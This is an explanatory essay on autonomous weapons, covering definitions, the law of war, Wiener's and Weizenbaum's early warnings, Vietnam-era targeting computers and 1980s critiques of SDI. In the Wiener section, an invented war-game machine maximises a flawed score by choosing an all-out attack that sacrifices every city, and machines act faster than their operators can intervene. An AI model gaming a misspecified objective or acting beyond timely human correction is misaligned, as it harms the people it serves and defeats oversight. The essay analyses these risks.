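# The early case against replacing human judgment with autonomous weapons, and the debate today

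## What it means to hand a military decision to a machine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and ships. The argument over how much more to delegate to machines dates from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines could act faster than the people responsible for them could follow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, a group of government experts there adopted a report on 4 September 2026 containing draft elements for a possible agreement. The treaty's review conference in November was to decide the mandate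 for any further talks.

An attack involves several decisions, and an army can give some of them to a machine and leave the rest to people. Both sides of the debate talk about "the decision" to attack as though there were only one.

### One attack, step by step

NATO's procedure for targets that appear during an operation has seven stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, goes through them in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and concludes that selecting a target is a process, parts of which happen long before anyone launches a weapon. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people have already chosen the kind of target, built the description that the weapon matches against, and set how close the match must be.

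Six steps are enough for comparing how weapons divide work between people and machines: detecting an object, identifying it, choosing it as the target, judging the likely harm to civilians, firing, and assessing the result. Five systems divide these steps in quite different ways.

A **sea mine** is the crudest example of handing a military decision to a machine. A crew lays it and leaves, and it explodes when a passing ship touches it or sets off a sensor for magnetism, noise or pressure. If anyone considered which ships might pass, they did so when laying the mine.

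The **Phalanx** is an automatic gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft. Once the crew switches it on, it can track an incoming missile and shoot at it without anyone pressing a button, because the attack may be over in seconds. An operator stands by to take control.

With a **homing missile**, a person chooses a particular tank or aircraft and the missile steers itself there. Some missiles lock on only after launch, which makes the person's choice less certain. The crew has to fire so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, meaning that a person has selected what they attack.

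The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

**Target-listing software** searches images, intercepted signals and other data and gives an officer a list of things or people to attack, perhaps in order of priority. It does not fire weapons. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who formally decides.

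| Step | Sea mine | Phalanx | Homing missile | Harpy | Target-listing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Mine | Gun | Person, with sensors | Munition | Software |
| Identify | Mine, by a preset trigger | Gun, by preset criteria | Person | Munition, by a preset library | Software proposes, officer checks |
| Choose the target | Mine | Gun, unless the crew stops it | Person | Munition | Software ranks, officer picks |
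| Judge likely harm | People, when laying it | People, when switching it on | Person, before launch | People, before launch, for the whole area | Officer |
| Fire | Mine | Gun, unless the crew stops it | Person launches, missile steers | Munition | People, with another weapon |
| Assess | People, if anyone | Gun and crew | People | People, by other means | People, sometimes with software |

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the criterion in the row on choosing the target. By that criterion, the mine, the Phalanx and the Harpy count as autonomous weapons, while the homing missile and the software do not. The software is excluded because an officer approves each entry, even though it may do far more than the Phalanx to determine who gets attacked. The value of that approval depends on how much time the officer has and how much the officer can see besides the machine's own output.

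A person is commonly said to be *in the loop* if each attack needs their approval, *on the loop* if they can stop an attack the machine has begun, and *out of the loop* if they can do neither. A person is in the loop with the homing missile and the software, on the loop with the Phalanx, and out of the loop with the mine and the Harpy when those are used as described above.

The shorthand describes how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company advertised them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each target. An operator on the loop can also be less of a safeguard than the term suggests. *The Principle of Humanity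 in Conflict*, an essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, notes that people in this role have often failed to call off a mistaken attack, with deadly results. The committee, a network of academics and other experts, published the essay as one member's personal view and did not endorse it.

### Two rules from the law of war

Nearly every argument about these weapons involves two rules from Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under *distinction*, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects, which the parties to a war must "at all times distinguish" from civilians and civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack on a military target can therefore be lawful even if it kills civilians,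 but it is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Applying the principle of distinction requires knowing what a particular object is. As Sari points out, agreeing that rocket launchers are military objects does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The law requires a weapon that its user can direct at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, found lawyers divided over whether a whole class of targets can be specific enough.

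Proportionality is harder because it depends on what is near the target. Striking a radar may be proportionate in an empty desert but not beside a hospital, and the person who launches a Harpy does not know where it will find one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must make sure beforehand that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody can do that without tight limits on targets, area and time, so the organisation wants those limits in a treaty.

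Sari thinks this asks for something impossible. If the duty is to check the particular object, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has found it, then the machine must do part of the checking after launch. Sari considers three alternatives, each with a drawback. The weapon could hand control back to a person before firing, which would sacrifice its speed. It could assess proportionality itself, which current systems cannot do. Or its makers could program it to break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk, which would make it much less useful.

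The two views lead to nearly the same conclusion about a gun on a warship far from any shipping lane, since the crew can foresee almost everything the gun might hit. But whether anyone can lawfully launch a weapon over a town may depend on which view is applied.

### Why the definition matters

Under the ICRC's broad definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, its sensors trigger an attack when their readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It need not contain artificial intelligence. Mines, guns like the Phalanx and some loitering munitions qualify. The Pentagon's definition is similar, but its directive explicitly excludes mines.

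A narrow definition covers far fewer weapons. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, called the Phalanx "automatic" because it repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits. Autonomous weapons proper would move about unsupervised in open surroundings for long periods, attack a variety of targets, and perhaps learn. Sauer granted that the contrast was artificial and that autonomy is a continuum. Still, by this definition only forerunners and demonstration models existed in 2016, although the Harpy dates from the early 1990s. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, also found few weapons in service that met the full description, and gave the Harpy as one of the few that could search for targets by themselves. There is now a stronger case that such weapons exist. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can find, select and attack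 targets without an operator, according to a Just Security report citing Ukrainian intelligence.

These choices determine what a treaty would require its members to give up. A ban on everything in the broad definition would prohibit guns that protect sailors from missiles, and the ICRAC essay accepts that any credible treaty would need an exception for them. A ban on the narrow category would have required states to give up almost nothing in 2016. That made it attractive as a preventive measure, but it would not have covered the mine or the Harpy.

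A single word can greatly change which weapons a definition covers. In the June 2026 draft from Geneva, the weapon had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. A Senate bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 has "identify, select, or engage". Read on its own, that "or" would cover ordinary homing missiles, which engage their targets without help even though a person selected them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that the Geneva delegations spent much of a week in September 2025 on whether "identify" belonged in the text. The word had been removed that May and was restored in December. The worry behind this sort of dispute is that if a weapon must do all three things alone to count, a state could keep it out of the category by giving a person a token part in one of them.

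Another question is whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how its owner uses it. A US statement to the Geneva talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), illustrates classification by use with a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous when fired at a tank that an operator has identified, but autonomous when sent to circle over an area and pick out tanks for itself, so a commander can change its category by changing the order.

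In September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks explained that the agreed characterization of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the experts had declined to tie it to a weapon's purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations machine transcript of the session. Attackers may pick out a specific group, such as one particular formation, but if they name only a class of targets and the weapon works out which members to hit, the weapon counts as autonomous. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of this passage "workable and principled" and warned governments against narrowing it.

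### Three separate questions

Both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons often argue on several grounds at once, so it helps to separate three questions.

Whether a machine can make the decision well is a question of fact, and the answer depends on the task. Klare observes that military vehicles may be fairly easy to tell from civilian ones in a large tank battle, but much harder where fighters use ordinary pickup trucks under tarpaulins. The answer also depends on how well people do, since they too misjudge figures in smoke or under fire. The ICRAC essay supports a ban but allows that a robot able to recognise armed people might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. If error were the only objection, every improvement in the machines would weaken the case for a ban. The essay argues that the remedy would then be regulation and a slow introduction until the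 technology was good enough.

Better sensors do not settle whether a person should still make the decision. The essay's principle is that machines shall not decide to kill. It does not claim to derive this principle from existing law or philosophy; the group declared it as something new. Sauer reports a related argument, that leaving a killing to an algorithm is wrong in itself because the algorithm cannot bear responsibility for it. A low error rate is little reason to give up this view, though people who care only about how many civilians die have little reason to adopt it.

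Letting machines make military decisions can be dangerous because of how a rival state reacts. Klare imagines a pack of uncrewed vessels trailing a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The submarine's captain, expecting to lose the missiles, might launch them. This could happen even if the vessels identified everything correctly, broke no rule of war, and had their owners' approval for every move. Sauer adds that nobody can test beforehand how two countries' systems will interact when they meet at high speed.

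The main positions in the debate give these questions different weight. One is to delegate decisions wherever a machine is useful and its use lawful. US policy leans this way, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve each attack. Another is to regulate the degree of human control. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. The strictest position is to require a person to make each decision to kill, however good the machine. Many campaigners express this as a demand for "meaningful human control" over every use of force. Even this position leaves some room for machines that fire by themselves. The ICRAC essay, for example, would allow a ship's gun to shoot down an incoming missile while a person watches.

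## Wiener and Weizenbaum on machines that decide in war, 1960–1976

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had also worked on weapons, and *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) traces cybernetics to the wartime problem of predicting where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on where automation might lead, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he urged readers to give up the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

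### A program that beat its programmer

The evidence against this belief was a program for playing checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It gave every legal move a score and played the move with the highest one. In simplified form:

score = (a × pieces) + (b × mobility) + (c × command of the board)

The weights a, b and c set how much each advantage counts. If they never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it in every game. Samuel's program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to favour the positions that had led to wins. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives the example of weighting command, mobility and pieces 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

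After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel. According to the book, Samuel was not an expert, and after some more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. His losses are therefore only modest evidence that the program played brilliantly. But Wiener's argument required only that Samuel could not foresee the program's moves, even though he had written all its rules. If he had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble winning.

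Learning changed the weights but not the definition of a win, which came from the rules of checkers.

### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener allowed that people could probably understand any machine sooner or later, but understanding it may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task. By then it is too late to correct the machine, much as a driver may see a wall only when the car is about to hit it.

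An off switch alone does not solve this. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their own limbs. An operator may likewise have a working switch but no information about when to use it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Even when a process is this slow, someone has to learn of the harm in time to prevent it.

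The operator of a Phalanx gun has the same problem, with only seconds in which to notice that the target is a friendly aircraft.

### Winning on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day determine when to press the button in a nuclear war, and that simpler machines that could not learn were probably already in use. A checkers program can learn from real games, but nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, and enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. The weapons would also have changed before the experience built up, so the machine would have to train on war games, as officers do.

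A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if this rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything else, including the nation's survival.

As an invented example, suppose a war game scores each strategy by enemy units destroyed minus friendly units lost. The country has 50 cities, which do not count as units.

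| Strategy | Enemy units destroyed | Own units lost | Score | Own cities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back and negotiate | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strike a few bases | 40 | 25 | 15 | 2 |
| All-out attack | 90 | 60 | **30** | 50 |

A machine told to maximise the score will choose an all-out attack, even though this leaves no country to enjoy the victory, because the score does not count the loss of cities. This involves no malfunction or intent to harm anyone.

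The obvious repair is to subtract *w* units from the score for each city lost. With *w* at 0.1, the all-out attack still scores highest, with 25 points. With *w* at 1, its score falls to −20, and the machine instead strikes a few bases, and two cities are lost. The machine holds back only if *w* is more than 5. Somebody has to choose *w*, because training on the game cannot supply it.

The result also depends on the forecasts. If *w* stays at 1 but the planners believe that the all-out attack would mean losing 10 cities instead of 50, the attack scores 20 and again ranks first. Wiener thought such an underestimate likely, because there were no experts on nuclear war and people who guessed low about the damage could pose as patriots. Generals and missile companies would have reasons to welcome a low guess.

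A wrong goal is most dangerous when there is too little time to intervene. A general who has the table above can read the last column and reject the plan. Wiener's warning was about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" after starting them, so their purpose has to be right beforehand.

### What the book added

In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener compared learning machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener added that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States, the Soviet Union or both were toying with the idea of using learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. He gave no evidence for this suspicion.

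In the book, Wiener also thought that one motive for handing over such a decision is to escape responsibility for it. A firing squad receives some blank cartridges among the live ones, so that each soldier can believe someone else fired the fatal shot. He expected the official who pressed the button in an atomic war to find similar comfort in a machine. Unlike the other two objections, this one would still apply if the machine chose well.

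Wiener was also unimpressed by the "failsafe" devices then in fashion, because they protect only against dangers that engineers have recognised. Engineers who know that a pump could burst can design it to empty itself if it fails. In the invented war game, a device to prevent accidental launches would not stop the all-out attack, because the program is supposed to recommend it.

Wiener still favored some automation, with people and machines each doing what they did best. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also proposed a translation machine that a human expert would correct and teach.

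### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, disagreed with him in a reply in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his argument: "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer specified.

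This is a good answer to the fear of rebellious machines, and Wiener had invited it. In his article, he takes seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind, and he compares machines to clever slaves who manage their masters. Many people had the same fear. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) listed both the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as versions of it. But the monster turns against its maker, whereas the apprentice's broom has no will and nearly drowns the boy by fetching water exactly as ordered.

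Wiener's argument about war games resembles the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom does what it was told and causes a flood. Samuel's reply does not answer this argument. The all-out attack in the table above is an example of a subsidiary intention, because the programmer asked for the highest score and the attack follows from that goal by the rules. A machine with a will of its own might refuse to attack, so Samuel's premise that machines do only what their instructions entail is what makes a badly chosen goal dangerous.

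Samuel and Wiener also meant different things by what people "put in". Samuel meant that a program's output follows from its instructions. Wiener agreed in one sense, but denied that the programmer must have foreseen everything that follows. Samuel's later victories over his program support his side a little, since they show that a person can catch up with a machine that learns. He could do so because losing at checkers did him no harm and he could play again.

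Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. That record is weak evidence about letting a learning machine decide when to launch, since no government is known to have done so.

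The same comments show how close the two men's views were. Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called this conclusion still valid. A war game that fails to count cities is one such stupidity. Samuel objected to blaming the computer for it, while Wiener advised against building it into something that nobody could stop in time.

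Some of Wiener's case is dated. He thought computers almost incapable of programming themselves or handling vague ideas, and doubted that they could translate well without an expert's help. They now do all of these things. His claim that machines can learn war only from games still holds for nuclear war, but drone makers can train their machines on recordings of real attacks. His argument about goals was strongest for programs that maximise a simple formula. A machine that can take instructions in ordinary language may follow them less literally, and researchers have begun to test this by having language models play war games. His argument about time has aged least, because the gap in speed between machines and people has grown.

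### Weizenbaum's different claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. In an account printed in the magazine Computers and People (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat hundreds of patients an hour. His secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He concluded that public decisions about a technology depend more on what people imagine it can do than on what it can actually do.

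Weizenbaum first applied this to war in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), an article for *Science*. He quoted Wiener's passage about criticism that comes too late and said this situation had arrived. His examples were "target selection systems used in Vietnam" and the Pentagon's war games, though he gave no details of either.

Weizenbaum traced the problem to programs that nobody fully understood, rather than to speed. Some programs rest on a theory. If a mathematics program has no bug and a user still thinks its answer is wrong, the user is disputing mathematics that can be looked up. Large military programs, by contrast, were assembled piecemeal by teams over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. As a result, officials made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly or dared to change for fear of breaking the system. Weizenbaum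 thought that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", because nobody answered for the machine's output.

He also cited a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971. He warned that a similar error in a military command system could launch a fleet of nuclear missiles.

So far this argument extends Wiener's, and better engineering could in principle answer it. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes a claim that engineering cannot answer. Weizenbaum wrote in the preface, which *Computers and People* reprinted, that there are tasks computers ought not to do, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked artificial intelligence by arguing about what computers could and could not do. Weizenbaum thought that computers could not imitate people in every respect, but he refused to rest his case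 on that.

The case rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's short summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that deciding is a computation, which can ultimately be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgment, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In the invented war game, finding the strategy with the highest score is deciding, but settling how many army units a city is worth takes judgment. A computer could produce that number too, perhaps by averaging the answers to a survey. Weizenbaum's objection would be the same however sensible the number looked, because he held that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", as Today in Science History quotes the book.

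*What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on Weizenbaum's book, lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he would have kept from computers. His distinction between calculation and judgment does not settle where each military task belongs. A gun that shoots down a missile over open sea does something close to calculation. Deciding whether expected civilian deaths are "excessive" compared with a military advantage looks much more like judgment, because the two have no common unit.

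Bruce Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) called the book a work about immorality and welcomed its challenge to "sharpen our moral criteria". Buchanan had helped build Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum's 1972 article cites as an example of software based on a proper theory. The challenge also applies to Weizenbaum. If a computer's plan would kill fewer people than a general's, anyone who insists on a human planner has to justify the additional deaths to the victims. Weizenbaum's answer depends on what people owe one another, which later writers on dignity and responsibility have tried to spell out.

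### What computers did in Vietnam

In two of Weizenbaum's examples from the Vietnam War, no computer makes a decision. He quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that the Pentagon's policy makers calculated when they should have judged. He also told a story, summarised in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. In both cases he was criticising the habit of treating moral questions as technical ones, which people can acquire without machines.

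The landmine story is broadly accurate. In the summer of 1966 the Jason group, academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, concluded that bombing North Vietnam was doing little to stop the North from supporting the war in the South. They proposed a barrier of mines and sensors across the supply routes. "Carpet bombing" is a loose description of the bombing campaign, which largely targeted roads, bridges and fuel stores. Other scientists objected on moral grounds. *Science Against the People*, an activist pamphlet reposted by Parallel Narratives, recounts how young French researchers chased the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a member of the group, out of the Collège de France. When they asked about his work for the Pentagon, he said he was not free to answer.

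The barrier grew into the "electronic battlefield", which guided the bombing instead of replacing it. Its main part was an Air Force programme called Igloo White. Aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, to pick up sounds and ground vibrations. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers helped staff work out where a convoy was heading, and the staff passed its position to bombers. The machines did the detecting and much of the identifying, and people ordered the attacks. They often approved strikes on targets nobody had seen, relying on vibration sensors that could not tell a soldier's footsteps from a farmer's.

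A different system, which scored the security of each hamlet in South Vietnam, is better documented. Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016) reprints an account by researchers who studied its effects. A mainframe computer turned reports on each hamlet into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number. It did not save or print the decimals, so Air Force planners saw only the rounded score. Two hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 would appear as a 2 and a 3, although there was no real difference between them.

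The researchers compared hamlets just above and just below these thresholds, which had been similar before the scores came out. The Air Force was substantially more likely to bomb those the computer had rounded down. In a 1969 trial, when officials calculated the scores but did not circulate them, the thresholds had made no difference. The bombing led more Vietnamese to join in Viet Cong activity, and attacks on troops and civilians increased. The loss of security then lowered the next quarter's score, which made further bombing more likely.

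This partly supports and partly contradicts what Weizenbaum said in 1972. Human planners chose the targets, so he exaggerated when he wrote that no human was responsible any longer. The scoring program would now be called a decision-support system. Yet the rounding helped determine which hamlets near a threshold the Air Force bombed, and no officer had decided that it should. The decimals were dropped because of the limits of computers at the time, and a modern system would keep them. But old hardware did not cause the feedback in which bombing lowered a hamlet's score and the lower score led to more bombing. The researchers published their account of this feedback more than forty years after the war, a longer delay than even Wiener had feared.

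## Computer scientists against automated battle command, 1981–1988

Planners had weeks to act on the output of the computer that scored Vietnamese hamlets. By 1981, the military computers that most worried computer scientists were those used to detect nuclear missiles, which could arrive within half an hour. That year, some researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California started a mailing list about computers and nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, the network that directed American air defences. As Finn and DuPont (2020) recount in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, the group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the summer of 1982. Its model was an organisation of doctors who opposed nuclear war.

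In 1983 the US government announced two programmes that gave the group something specific to oppose. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Strategic Computing, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was meant to produce artificial intelligence for new military machines.

### Launch on warning

CPSR's members also worried about launch on warning, a policy older than either programme. It means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The computer scientist Alan Borning set out the timetable in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). A Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites could detect its burning engine within seconds, computers took a few minutes to process the signal, and radars could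 pick up the missile about halfway through its flight. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

Supporters of launch on warning argued that missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. A country that waited for the first explosion might have few land-based missiles left, although its submarines would survive. Firing on warning would let it use all its missiles, but if the warning was false, it would have started the war. Borning expected that any government adopting the policy would put it into effect only in a crisis. It would then be relying on sensors it did not fully trust when caution mattered most.

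Borning gave an example from 5 October 1960, when the American warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The equipment was working, but nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

False alarms in 1979 and 1980 brought the subject into the newspapers, and activists took it up. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, called the policy "the Pentagon's computer game". Some insiders disliked it too. According to the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, an army officer who worked in the Carter White House, advised dropping the launch-under-attack option from the nuclear war plan. He warned that explosions from the first American salvo could destroy American missiles arriving later. The government ignored his advice.

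### What DARPA wanted to build

In October 1983, DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan on which it expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years. To show why the military needed better computers, the plan describes a failure from a recent conflict. A computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four. The aircraft in each group then quickly turned in four different directions. The radar kept pointing near the average of their positions, by then empty sky, until it had lost all four.

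The remedy was simple, but the crews in the field could not apply it. Engineers had to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash programme.

DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt. It put much of its hope in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the road is blocked, look for a way round". It chose three applications to drive the research.

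| Application | What the machine would do | What people would do | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive up to 50 km across country, identify objects of interest and report back | Set the destination and the task | About 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second |
| Pilot's associate | Watch the aircraft's systems, advise on tactics and take over chores | Fly and fight, having agreed beforehand what it may do by itself | Several thousand rules for basic flight systems alone |
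| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Guess the enemy's intentions, propose and simulate responses, then write the orders | Choose among the responses | About 20,000 rules |

Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second.

None of the three was designed to choose and attack targets by itself. The battle management system would count today as a decision-support system, since the commander picked the course of action. But the system would have drawn up the options, predicted how each would turn out, ranked them and explained which looked best.

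DARPA's ambitions went further than these three projects. It imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out distant attacks, and it named weapons delivery as a possible mission for the land vehicle. It thought it likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" in defence against nuclear missiles, because of the speed of reaction required. It also acknowledged that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly.

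DARPA had a reasonable case for the programme. Pilots and ships' crews were receiving more information than they could absorb, and the United States counted on better technology to hold off larger armies. DARPA argued that stronger defences would make a major war less likely, and that intelligent machines would leave people free "to define objectives and to render judgments". According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers included the military applications partly to satisfy generals and justify the spending to Congress. Many computer scientists, including some at Xerox, supported the programme because it would pay for research they wanted to do.

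In April 1984, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked officials who would decide to fire a missile defence. The officials included DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth. According to newspaper reports, they said that hitting missiles soon after launch might require a computer to decide, because a person would be too slow. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth said that he certainly hadn't told him. Senator Joseph Biden asked about a mistake that might provoke the Soviet Union. When Cooper suggested that technology might keep the president from making such a mistake, Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

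The officials were talking about interceptors, which would have been aimed at missiles, not cities. Launching them by mistake might have killed nobody, but Soviet officers would have had to guess what the launch meant.

### The critics' answer to DARPA

Ornstein wrote CPSR's main reply, *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*, with Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published their argument in 1984. In a passage that Finn and DuPont quote, they wrote that artificial intelligence, like any other computer system, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They called this a "fundamental limit" on its reliability and opposed letting it make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

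Calling the weakness "fundamental" needs some defence, since DARPA was proposing to spend $600 million to address it. An expert system contains answers to the questions its makers thought to ask. More rules cover more situations, and rules can combine to cover cases nobody listed, but somebody still has to decide what the rules are about. The radar's designers, for example, had thought about decoys and evasive flying but not about a simple change of formation.

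DARPA took the radar as proof that military computers needed more intelligence. The critics could cite it too, because an enemy looks for whatever the designers left out and will eventually find an omission in a more intelligent machine as well. What happened is consistent with both conclusions. How much the disagreement matters depends on whether an army can withstand its losses until the fault is repaired. A few days with a faulty radar are bad but survivable, while a nuclear exchange would not leave a few days for repairs.

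Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also objected to DARPA's reason for needing automation. The agency had observed that faster, longer-range weapons were speeding up battles and so increasing the number of computers needed to keep up, and it treated this as a condition the armed forces had to meet. The critics saw faster weapons as creating the demand for automation. A country that responds to them with faster machines leaves its rival less time to think, which gives the rival the same reason to automate.

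This argument is stronger against building new fast weapons than against defending a ship from existing ones. Regardless of what started the arms race, a captain with a missile 20 seconds away needs a gun that fires automatically.

### Software that nobody can try out

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was harder for the Pentagon to dismiss because he had worked on software for US Navy aircraft and had no general objection to military research. In 1985 he joined a panel advising SDI on computing, then resigned. In his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that the programme's goals "cannot be attained" and that he had watched the money "dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings. He set out his reasons in a series of short essays.

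Parnas started from a difference between software and other kinds of engineering. If a bridge has carried a 20-tonne lorry and a 40-tonne lorry, an engineer can be confident that it will carry one of 30 tonnes. Tests of a program don't justify the same confidence, because changing a single digit can send it down a different path. Testers also cannot try every path. A hypothetical program that depends on 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion billion. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 36,500 years.

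Most software becomes reliable because people use it, run into its faults and have them fixed. Parnas argued that missile-defence software could not improve in this way because its first realistic trial would be a nuclear attack, which would be over before any programmer could correct a mistake. The software would also have to tell warheads from decoys designed to fool it, while the enemy was destroying some of the computers it ran on.

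Simulated attacks are the obvious substitute, and a little arithmetic shows how far they can go. Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in any one attack. The chance that it gets through *n* attacks without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system with failure rate *p* would have less than a 5 percent chance of *n* successes in a row, then *n* successes in a row are good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. The cut-off is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 flawless simulations would suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent. But the calculation assumes that the real attack resembles the simulated ones, and Soviet planners would have worked hard to make it different.

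Borning made a similar point about the warning systems already in service. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never both been on high alert at the same time. The highest-level American warning conference, which would bring in the president, had never met. He also noted that programs increasingly merged data from many sensors into a single picture, which left people less time to check it. He added that a program usually gave no sign when it was working beyond its limits.

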